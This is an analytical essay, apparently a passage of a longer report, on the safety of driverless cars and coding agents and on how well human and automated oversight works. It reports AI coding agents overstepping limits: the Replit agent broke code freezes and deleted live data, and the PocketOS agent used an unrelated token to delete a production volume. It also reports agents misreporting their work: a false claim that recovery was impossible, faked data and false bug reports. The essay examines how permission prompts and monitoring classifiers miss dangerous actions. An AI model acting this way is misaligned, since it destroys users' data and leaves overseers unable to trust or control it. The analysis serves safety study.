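Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to show that its cars cause fewer deaths, and it does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes. Its figures imply three crashes involving serious injury or death, of which zero to three could have been fatal. The table applies the same 95% limit to each possible number of fatal crashes.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Upper limit per 100 million miles | Total miles needed to get below 1.09 |
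|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |
| 3 | 2.86 | 711 million |

If Waymo had had no fatal crashes, it would have been just short of Kalra and Paddock's target at the end of June and would have passed it within about a week. One fatal crash, even if another driver caused it, would put the upper limit above 1.4, the top of the recent human range.

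The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national figures count one death over the miles that both cars drove, but Waymo would count a fatal crash if either car was one of its own. A fairer benchmark would therefore be somewhat higher than 1.09 and easier for Waymo to beat.

The figures on serious injuries are still good indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, so they probably kill fewer people too, unless their rare crashes are unusually deadly, which will take more miles of driving to rule out.

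### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that started moving again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign. Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Waymo finished updating the software in all 3,067 affected cars by November 17, 2025, and formally recalled them in December.

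The violations continued, and the Austin school district had counted 24 by January 2026 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

In a January 12 incident in Austin, a remote human agent made the critical mistake. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt.

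In this case the software stopped correctly and sent a sensible question to its human supervisor, whose wrong answer led it to pass the bus illegally. Recognising the lights on a school bus doesn't take an expert. Markey's office asks whether the supervisor had an American driving licence, but the supervisor was working in Michigan, and Waymo's staff with foreign licences are in the Philippines. The NTSB has not yet explained why the supervisor answered wrongly. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus, either making the same mistake or ignoring the law.

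The case also weakens the industry's assurance that cars will reject dangerous advice. A car can use its sensors to detect a cyclist and reject a path that would hit them, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a query it sent because its confidence was low.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. These incidents show that the update was not enough, but they don't prove that it had no effect, because the fleet was growing and school districts were watching for violations.

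The 3/n rule helps explain how such a fault can survive testing. If a developer's cars correctly handle all 1,000 stopped school buses they meet in testing, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a fleet that met 10,000 stopped buses a week would illegally pass about 30 of them. Millions of miles on streets without stopped school buses would not reduce that uncertainty.

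### One fault in every car

A software fault can affect every car that runs the same version, while one human driver's misunderstanding of a rule doesn't automatically spread to other drivers. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its cars because they might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). One storm could trigger that fault in many cars on the same afternoon.

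Shared software also allows one correction to reach the whole fleet within days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. Every affected car had received an interim fix for flooded lanes by the time Waymo filed its report. But a quick correction can be incomplete, as the school bus update was, and every car then has the same remaining fault.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent an agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

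Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. It is reasonable for one car to wait for advice at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but hundreds of cars doing so at once can block a city.

An example shows how quickly this can happen, though its numbers are invented because Waymo does not publish its request rates. Suppose 70 agents take 20 seconds over each request, so they can answer 210 a minute. On a normal day, 1,000 cars each send one request an hour. About 17 requests arrive every minute, and most agents are free. During a blackout, each car sends a request every three minutes, so 333 arrive every minute, 123 more than the agents can answer. After ten minutes, 1,230 requests are waiting, and a new one takes about six minutes to reach an agent.

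A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars need help at different times. A power cut, a flood or a faulty update can make them all need it at once. Doubling the staff could solve this problem, but most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, pointed out that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might need to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

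During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It later began updating the fleet with more information about regional power cuts. If that works, the cars should send fewer requests during an outage, which addresses the cause of the backlog better than adding staff would.

Koopman wants regulators to go further and require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Ordinary mileage can't provide that proof. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, but the 3/n rule treats failures as independent, and a disaster affects hundreds of cars at once. Here, n is closer to the number of disasters the fleet has been through than to the number of miles driven.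 Waymo could learn more from a rehearsal in which hundreds of cars lose their connection or request help within the same few minutes.

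## The Replit database deletion

Developers can limit which databases and servers a coding agent can change, much as Waymo limits which streets its cars can use. In July 2025, Replit had set no such limit on its AI agent, which builds software for people who may not know how to program. The agent deleted a customer's live data after he had told it not to change anything.

The customer was Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He was "vibe coding", which means describing an app in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. He was enthusiastic at first. Halfway through the fourth day, he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan and didn't mind, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

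### What happened

A production database holds the live data that an app's users depend on. Developers normally build and test with a separate development database, where mistakes do little harm. Replit used a single database for both, and SaaStr admits that its team never considered this possibility.

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The agent's written instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025).
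2. The agent kept making changes. On July 18, Lemkin posted that it had deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.
3. The agent told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore a database and that it had destroyed every version.
4. His team used the rollback feature, and it worked.
5. On July 20, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze. The agent broke it within seconds.

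Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

### What the agent said about itself

Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the data, and Masad agreed in his reply. The explanation of how and why it did so comes almost entirely from the agent and is inconsistent.

In the messages that 80 Level quotes, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" when the database appeared empty and had run `npm run db:push`, which uses a tool called Drizzle to make a database's tables match the app's code. It said it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle reported "No changes detected". But if the database already looked empty and Drizzle found nothing to change, the command probably changed nothing and something else had probably emptied the database earlier. Masad promised a postmortem, according to NDTV, but Replit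 does not appear to have published one, so the cause is still unclear.

Fortune (2025) reported that the agent also wrote that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds", although Lemkin was on about the ninth day of his experiment. When a language model has to explain its actions, it writes something plausible given the conversation so far. A dramatic confession is plausible after an angry customer has found an empty database, whether or not it is accurate.

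Lemkin called the agent's false statement about recovery a lie. Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, which makes a wrong guess more likely. The Stack pointed out that Replit's public quick-start guide already said a rollback also reverses database changes. The false statement could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a customer who believed it might never have tried the rollback. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

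### What an expert watching could have done

Uber's operator in Tempe had two to four seconds to notice a pedestrian and brake, whereas a database command can finish before anyone has time to read it. An expert watching Lemkin's session might also have seen nothing alarming in `db:push`, an ordinary command during development. To recognise the danger, they would have had to remember both the freeze and that Replit's test database was also the live one.

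An expert's best chance to intervene would have come earlier. Lemkin wrote that the agent had been "constantly ignoring code freezes", and a cautious engineer might have stopped using it after the first violation. An expert could also have asked at the start which database the agent was connected to, and read the recovery instructions after the deletion. Those two checks would have taken a few minutes and don't require continuous supervision.

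### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, another coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, whose software manages bookings for car rental companies. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened:

1. The agent was working in a staging environment, which is a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials.
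2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It searched for an access token (a password for software) and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the production volume was gone, along with the backups that Railway stored inside it.

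The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

The request identified the volume only by an ID beginning "3d2c42fb", so an expert could not have told from it that the volume held live data. The search for a token outside the task was a better warning sign, but someone would have had to be reading closely at that moment to catch it, during a job that Crane calls routine.

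PocketOS already had a separate test environment and written rules against destructive commands. The agent later listed the rules it had broken. Like Lemkin's freeze, those rules made a destructive command less likely but could not block one that the token permitted.

### Blaming the permissions

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the request had a valid token, so Railway's system carried it out as it would for any other program. The token gave access to the whole account. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed. He concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

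Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps offsite backups for disasters and that the deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

Railway's staff already knew about the weakness. After another customer lost a volume on April 13, an employee explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions sent by software were immediate and permanent, while deletions people made through the website could be undone within 48 hours.

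Amazon blamed permissions more bluntly after an outage involving its Kiro coding agent. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused the outage by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment", according to TechTarget. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reported that the outage lasted 13 hours in December 2025, and cited an unnamed source who said engineers had let the agent work without intervention. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage affected one service in one region, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused it.

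Amazon is right that permissions determine how much a mistake can destroy, but how often such mistakes happen depends on the agent's behaviour. A person with the same access might have chosen a safer repair. Even if Amazon is entirely right about the cause, the remedy is to give agents less access.

### How containment works

Containment limits the damage an agent can do each time it fails, even if the failure rate and the detection rate stay the same. It suits unevenly reliable systems because nobody has to predict when the agent will fail.

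- **Separate databases.** An app finds its database through a setting. In Replit's current design, that setting points to the development database while the agent is working and to the production database in the published app. If the agent runs a destructive command, it damages only test data.
- **Limited credentials.** Replit's agent can't modify the production database, though it can usually read a copy. PocketOS shows why separation alone isn't enough, since its agent left the test environment with a token that worked everywhere.
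- **Backups out of reach.** A backup is little use if the command that deletes the data deletes the backup too. It should need different credentials and be stored somewhere else.
- **Reversible actions.** With a "soft delete", the system hides the data and erases it only after a delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) extended the website's 48-hour delay to requests from software. PocketOS would have had 48 hours to respond instead of nine seconds, which is 19,200 times as long.
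- **A planning-only mode.** The agent can discuss the project and write a list of tasks but can't change code or data until the user approves the plan, as Replit's *Plan Mode* explains.

Narrower credentials might not have protected PocketOS's data. Most of the token types Abdelwahab lists differ in which projects or environments they cover, and he doesn't say that they restrict what someone can do there. If the token had to manage domains for the live service, limiting it to that service might still have let it delete the service's data. Crane therefore wants tokens that allow only specific operations.

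Replit made several changes after Lemkin's posts. It introduced the separate databases on July 21, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025). In August, Replit's head of developer relations, Matt Palmer (2025), announced the agent's access to documentation, and in September Replit (2025) released the planning mode. In October, Palmer announced that Replit would keep deleted databases for a week.

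| Change | Date | Likely effect on Lemkin's case |
|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | July 21, 2025, in beta for new apps | Would have protected the live data |
| Agent can consult Replit's documentation | August 1, 2025 | Might have prevented the false statement about recovery |
| Planning-only mode | September 5, 2025 | Would have blocked changes for as long as he stayed in it |
| Deleted databases kept for seven days | October 31, 2025 | Little, because the rollback already worked |

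The separation also means that a rollback no longer restores live data. It restored Lemkin's because his live and test data shared a database. According to Replit's recovery guide, a rollback now never changes the production database. Users can instead restore that database separately, by default to any second within the past seven days.

The planning mode may have become weaker. Another Replit page says that planning no longer needs a separate mode and that users who want a plan without implementation should say so explicitly. If that page describes the current product, a freeze again depends on the agent following an instruction.

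Containment can also cost much less than supervision. Suppose a company runs 10,000 one-hour agent sessions a year, and in one of them the agent destroys a database worth $200,000. Paying someone $50 an hour to watch every session would cost $500,000, more than the loss, even if the watcher caught the deletion in time. If good backups cost $10,000 a year and a recovery costs $2,000, containment costs $12,000. These numbers are invented, but containment will have a similar advantage wherever disasters are rare and recovery is cheap.

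### What containment misses

Containment does not catch code that is subtly wrong. Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and false reports, and the agent filled one database with 4,000 fictional people. Separate databases would not have exposed any of this. If an agent writes code that miscalculates invoices and the user publishes it, the app will have full permission to write to the production database and will record the wrong amounts there. Someone has to check the code to find that kind of error.

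Backups help only if somebody notices the error in time. With a seven-day recovery window, if someone discovers an error on the eighth day, every correct copy may already be gone. Restoring a backup also replaces all the live data, so undoing a three-day-old error discards three days of genuine orders unless someone copies them back. Backups can't undo some actions, such as emailing 10,000 customers.

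When a user publishes an app, Replit updates the production database to match any changes the agent made to the structure of the development database. It warns about changes that could remove data, offers to test them on a copy and waits for approval. But if the user renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename, Replit deletes the column's data. A user who has never worked with databases may not understand what they are approving.

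The restrictions also make the agent less useful. With read-only access, it can diagnose a failing live service but can't repair it, and fast repairs are a good reason to want an agent. A company can instead grant wider access and require a person to approve each risky command. This keeps the agent useful but depends on that person reading what they approve.

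## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Anthropic originally built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask for this kind of approval. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in what is now called Manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, and the user allows or refuses each one. This works only if the user reads the request.

Anthropic came to doubt that users were doing so. In August 2026 it announced auto mode as the new default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic later extended the default to its other plans.

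### Approval fatigue

People who face a long series of permission requests tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of them, while a user who reads none will approve 100%. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

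The rejected plans show that users push back on some requests. But plans come up far less often than commands and are easier to read. Rejecting a plan also doesn't mean it was dangerous. The option in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change, so in many of the 39% of cases, the user may have wanted the work done differently.

Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy people. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed, and for those users an automatic check replaces almost no supervision.

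*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them, and 21% that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

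However, 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who skims a request to list files but reads a request to delete them loses very little. The risk is that, while clicking through dozens of requests, they won't notice which kind they are looking at.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this by hiring 1,053 people through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran.

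The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, the model that checks commands in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
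| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. The testers and the classifier probably had trouble with some of the same commands, so a human is a less useful backup than you would expect from the testers' 13.6% catch rate.

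Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles the one in vigilance experiments, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly and carelessly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when the dangerous command would appear, so it is hard to know how much of the drop is due to fatigue.

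### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the machine. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who read a dangerous command but approved it because it would only affect a test machine would count as having missed it. Knowing about the evaluation may have made testers more careful, but it gave them no particular reason to study the permission prompts. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how many dangerous commands developers would catch at work.

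It also provides little evidence about experts. Anthropic calls the participants "professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic doesn't break down the results by experience. With one command per person, we can't tell whether a seventh of the testers were always careful or all of them were careful a seventh of the time. In the first case, a company could find the careful people and give them the job.

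Anthropic was also evaluating its own product shortly before making it the default. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or explain who chose them. If Anthropic also decided what counted as dangerous, a classifier that follows Anthropic's rules about danger has an advantage. The experiment has no figure for false alarms either, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

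These problems make the exact figures doubtful, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would still miss almost half.

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

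This task was easier because the requests were in plain language, there were only 18, and more than a third were overreach, so the rarity effect had little chance to appear. Some of the overreach was mild, such as buying $12 of travel insurance, and participants may have approved it because they liked the idea. The detection rate for permission prompts depends on what the prompts look like and how often the requests are overreach.

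Yan's other results are less encouraging about fixing the prompts. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten to the participant. People blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made them more careful. Another group could set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

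### How the automatic check works

In auto mode, each action goes through up to four steps:

1. Claude Code generally lets through actions that only read information, edits to files in the project folder, and commands that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Almost everything else goes to the classifier before it runs. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so it judges what the agent is doing and not how well the agent argues for it.
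3. A quick first pass decides whether the action might be dangerous, and errs towards blocking.
4. If the first pass objects, the classifier reasons through the case and makes a final decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that adding the last step to the first pass reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, based on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff. But on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the share that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few examples, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

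In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Judging whether a user has agreed is harder than spotting a clearly dangerous command, which may be why the miss rate was higher than the 11% in the later experiment.

Independent researchers found much higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous tasks. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81% for Claude Code. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports rates of 54% to 93% for three coding agents. Ji and colleagues say their result reflects a different kind of work and doesn't contradict the 17%.

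When Yang and colleagues added the limits of the task to the user's request, such as whose files the agent could delete, the checkers missed only 8% to 26% of the actions that had depended on those unstated limits. The agents also proposed no out-of-bounds actions when each repeated 128 tasks with the limits stated. The researchers took these limits from the benchmark's answer key, so a real user's instructions would be less complete. Still, users could prevent more damage by taking a minute to write down what the agent may touch than by approving commands all afternoon.

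An invented example shows how much the choice of miss rate matters. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous.

| Check | Miss rate | Dangerous commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person, as in Anthropic's experiment | 86.4% | 1.4 |
| Classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | 8.9 |
| Classifier, real cases of overstepping | 17% | 8.3 |
| Classifier, deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% | 1.9 |

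Participants in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each prompt when they had to approve everything. At that speed, the person in the first row would work for 22 hours to stop one or two dangerous commands. At the 0.4% rate, the classifier would wrongly block about 40 harmless commands, but the agent could often get the same result another way. The last row probably understates the classifier's small advantage over a person, because the person's rate comes from clearly dangerous commands, and people would probably miss more of the ambiguous ones too.

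### When the check hands back to a person

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. If nobody is there to ask, the action doesn't run.

This is supervision by exception, in which the classifier determines when the user is involved. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need about 5,000 harmless actions to reach 20 mistaken blocks, so a pause usually deserves attention. Anthropic says pauses usually happen because the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The handover does not stop a dangerous action that the classifier allows.

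Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of such changes, and that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully.

In Anthropic's own experiment, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so this advice makes more sense if the user reads a few important changes closely and leaves the rest to the classifier. Claude Code lets users write rules that force a prompt for particular commands even in auto mode. A developer could require a prompt for every change to the live database and get two prompts a week instead of 200 a day. The experiment didn't test whether people read such prompts more carefully, and Yan's results are a reason not to assume they do.

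Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, the kind of limit that would have protected Lemkin's database.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database would score 7 out of 10 for severity.

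Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic concludes that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. This evidence does come from people working on their own projects.

However, both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10 serious incidents in the same number of sessions. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though neither mode was safer. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged, or how many there were in total.

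Users also chose their own mode. A developer might well have used auto mode for a small test and manual approval for the company's live systems, especially since Anthropic recommended human review for those. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm because the work was riskier. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

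### What experienced users do

Before auto mode existed, users who tired of the prompts could let Claude Code run without any approvals. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that users did this more as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy. On this view, experienced users have stopped approving each step and have become skilled at watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

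The same numbers could also appear without anyone becoming more watchful. Suppose a user objects to something in nine turns out of 100. With manual approval, they might express four of those objections by refusing a prompt and five by interrupting. Under auto-approval they have no prompts to refuse, so all nine objections become interruptions, and their interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%.

Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more guidance, and the product started everyone on manual approval, so some of the shift is people changing a setting. There may also be a selection effect. The data covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day and may have differed from ordinary users from the start.

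The reasons for interrupting suggest that users were mostly steering the agent. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's five main reasons do not include preventing a dangerous action, though some of the corrections may have prevented one. An AI model sorted the interruptions into these categories.

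*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. About 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Reasons for intervening included a misunderstood task or wrong direction (65%) and a risky or destructive command (34%).

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with other protections, which they should have done if granting autonomy were a considered strategy. These developers were more likely to approve actions without close review, and no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code weren't reliably more careful about its actions either. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others.

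Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and click through more prompts. The figures are self-reported, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable.

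Another problem with supervision by interruption is that the user may not get a useful chance to interrupt. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 public incidents in which a coding agent didn't behave as its user expected. No report described anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 cases the user noticed only after the damage. These figures don't show how often interruption fails, because Yan chose incidents with detailed records, and people who stop an agent in time have less reason to file a report.

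The evidence therefore supports both interpretations, for different kinds of failure. A developer who notices after five minutes that an agent is rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it and lose only five minutes' work. Experience probably makes people better at catching such mistakes, and approving every step would add little. But an agent can delete a database in one command, and a developer who has turned off the prompts has no chance to refuse. For that kind of failure, the shift to auto-approval looks more like declining care, unless an automatic check or limited access replaces the prompt.

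A better test would be to plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands in the sessions of new and experienced users and count how many each group stopped. Interruption rates aren't enough to answer the question, because they don't include failures that nobody noticed.

Anthropic uses the autonomy study to argue that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later experiment strengthens that argument, since a company could comply fully with such a rule even if its reviewers approved 97% of requests. Anthropic proposes asking instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. That question is better but harder to check, and the answer may not carry over from software to other work. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, but Anthropic notes that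 in fields where checking an output takes as much expertise as producing it, people may be slower to give up step-by-step approval, or may replace it with something else.

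## Expert review of finished AI work

A developer who no longer approves Claude Code's commands one by one can still read the finished code before anyone uses it. This review is worthwhile only if finding the errors takes less time than doing the task by hand.

### Checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of how well people check an AI agent's work. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites, runs code, and keeps a log of its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who knew something about AI agents.

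In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and checked the results. Their final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. Another participant decided "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website.

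The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what a correct answer required. Each format was tested on different tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

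For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist. The display also listed the agent's assumptions and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Original display | New display |
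|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful improvement. The entire increase came from reviewers rejecting two fewer right answers. They detected 54% of the wrong answers with either display.

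The change in confidence may matter more. With the original display, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have sent the doubtful cases to a second reviewer. With the new display, they were about equally confident either way, so their confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Princeton tests measured this same property, called discrimination, in AI agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the change came from the green ticks beside each requirement, which appeared whenever the agent's log recorded the requirement as met, even if it wasn't.

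The study had so few participants that its results are only suggestive. The true detection rate could plausibly be between about 35% and 72%, and the study could easily have missed a real difference between the displays. The time saved on caught errors could be zero, and the plausible range for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. The researchers point out the low statistical power.

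The reviewers probably did better in this setting than they would in ordinary use. Half the answers were wrong, so the rarity effect had little chance to appear, and people spent almost four minutes on each answer. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life. But they were checking answers to somebody else's questions under a soft five-minute limit, and they might be more careful with a purchase of their own.

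### When review costs more than it saves

Suppose a task takes h minutes to do by hand. Delegating it to an AI system takes a minutes to give instructions and r minutes to review the result. The work is acceptable with probability p, and otherwise the person does the task by hand after all. The expected time is

a + r + (1 − p)h.

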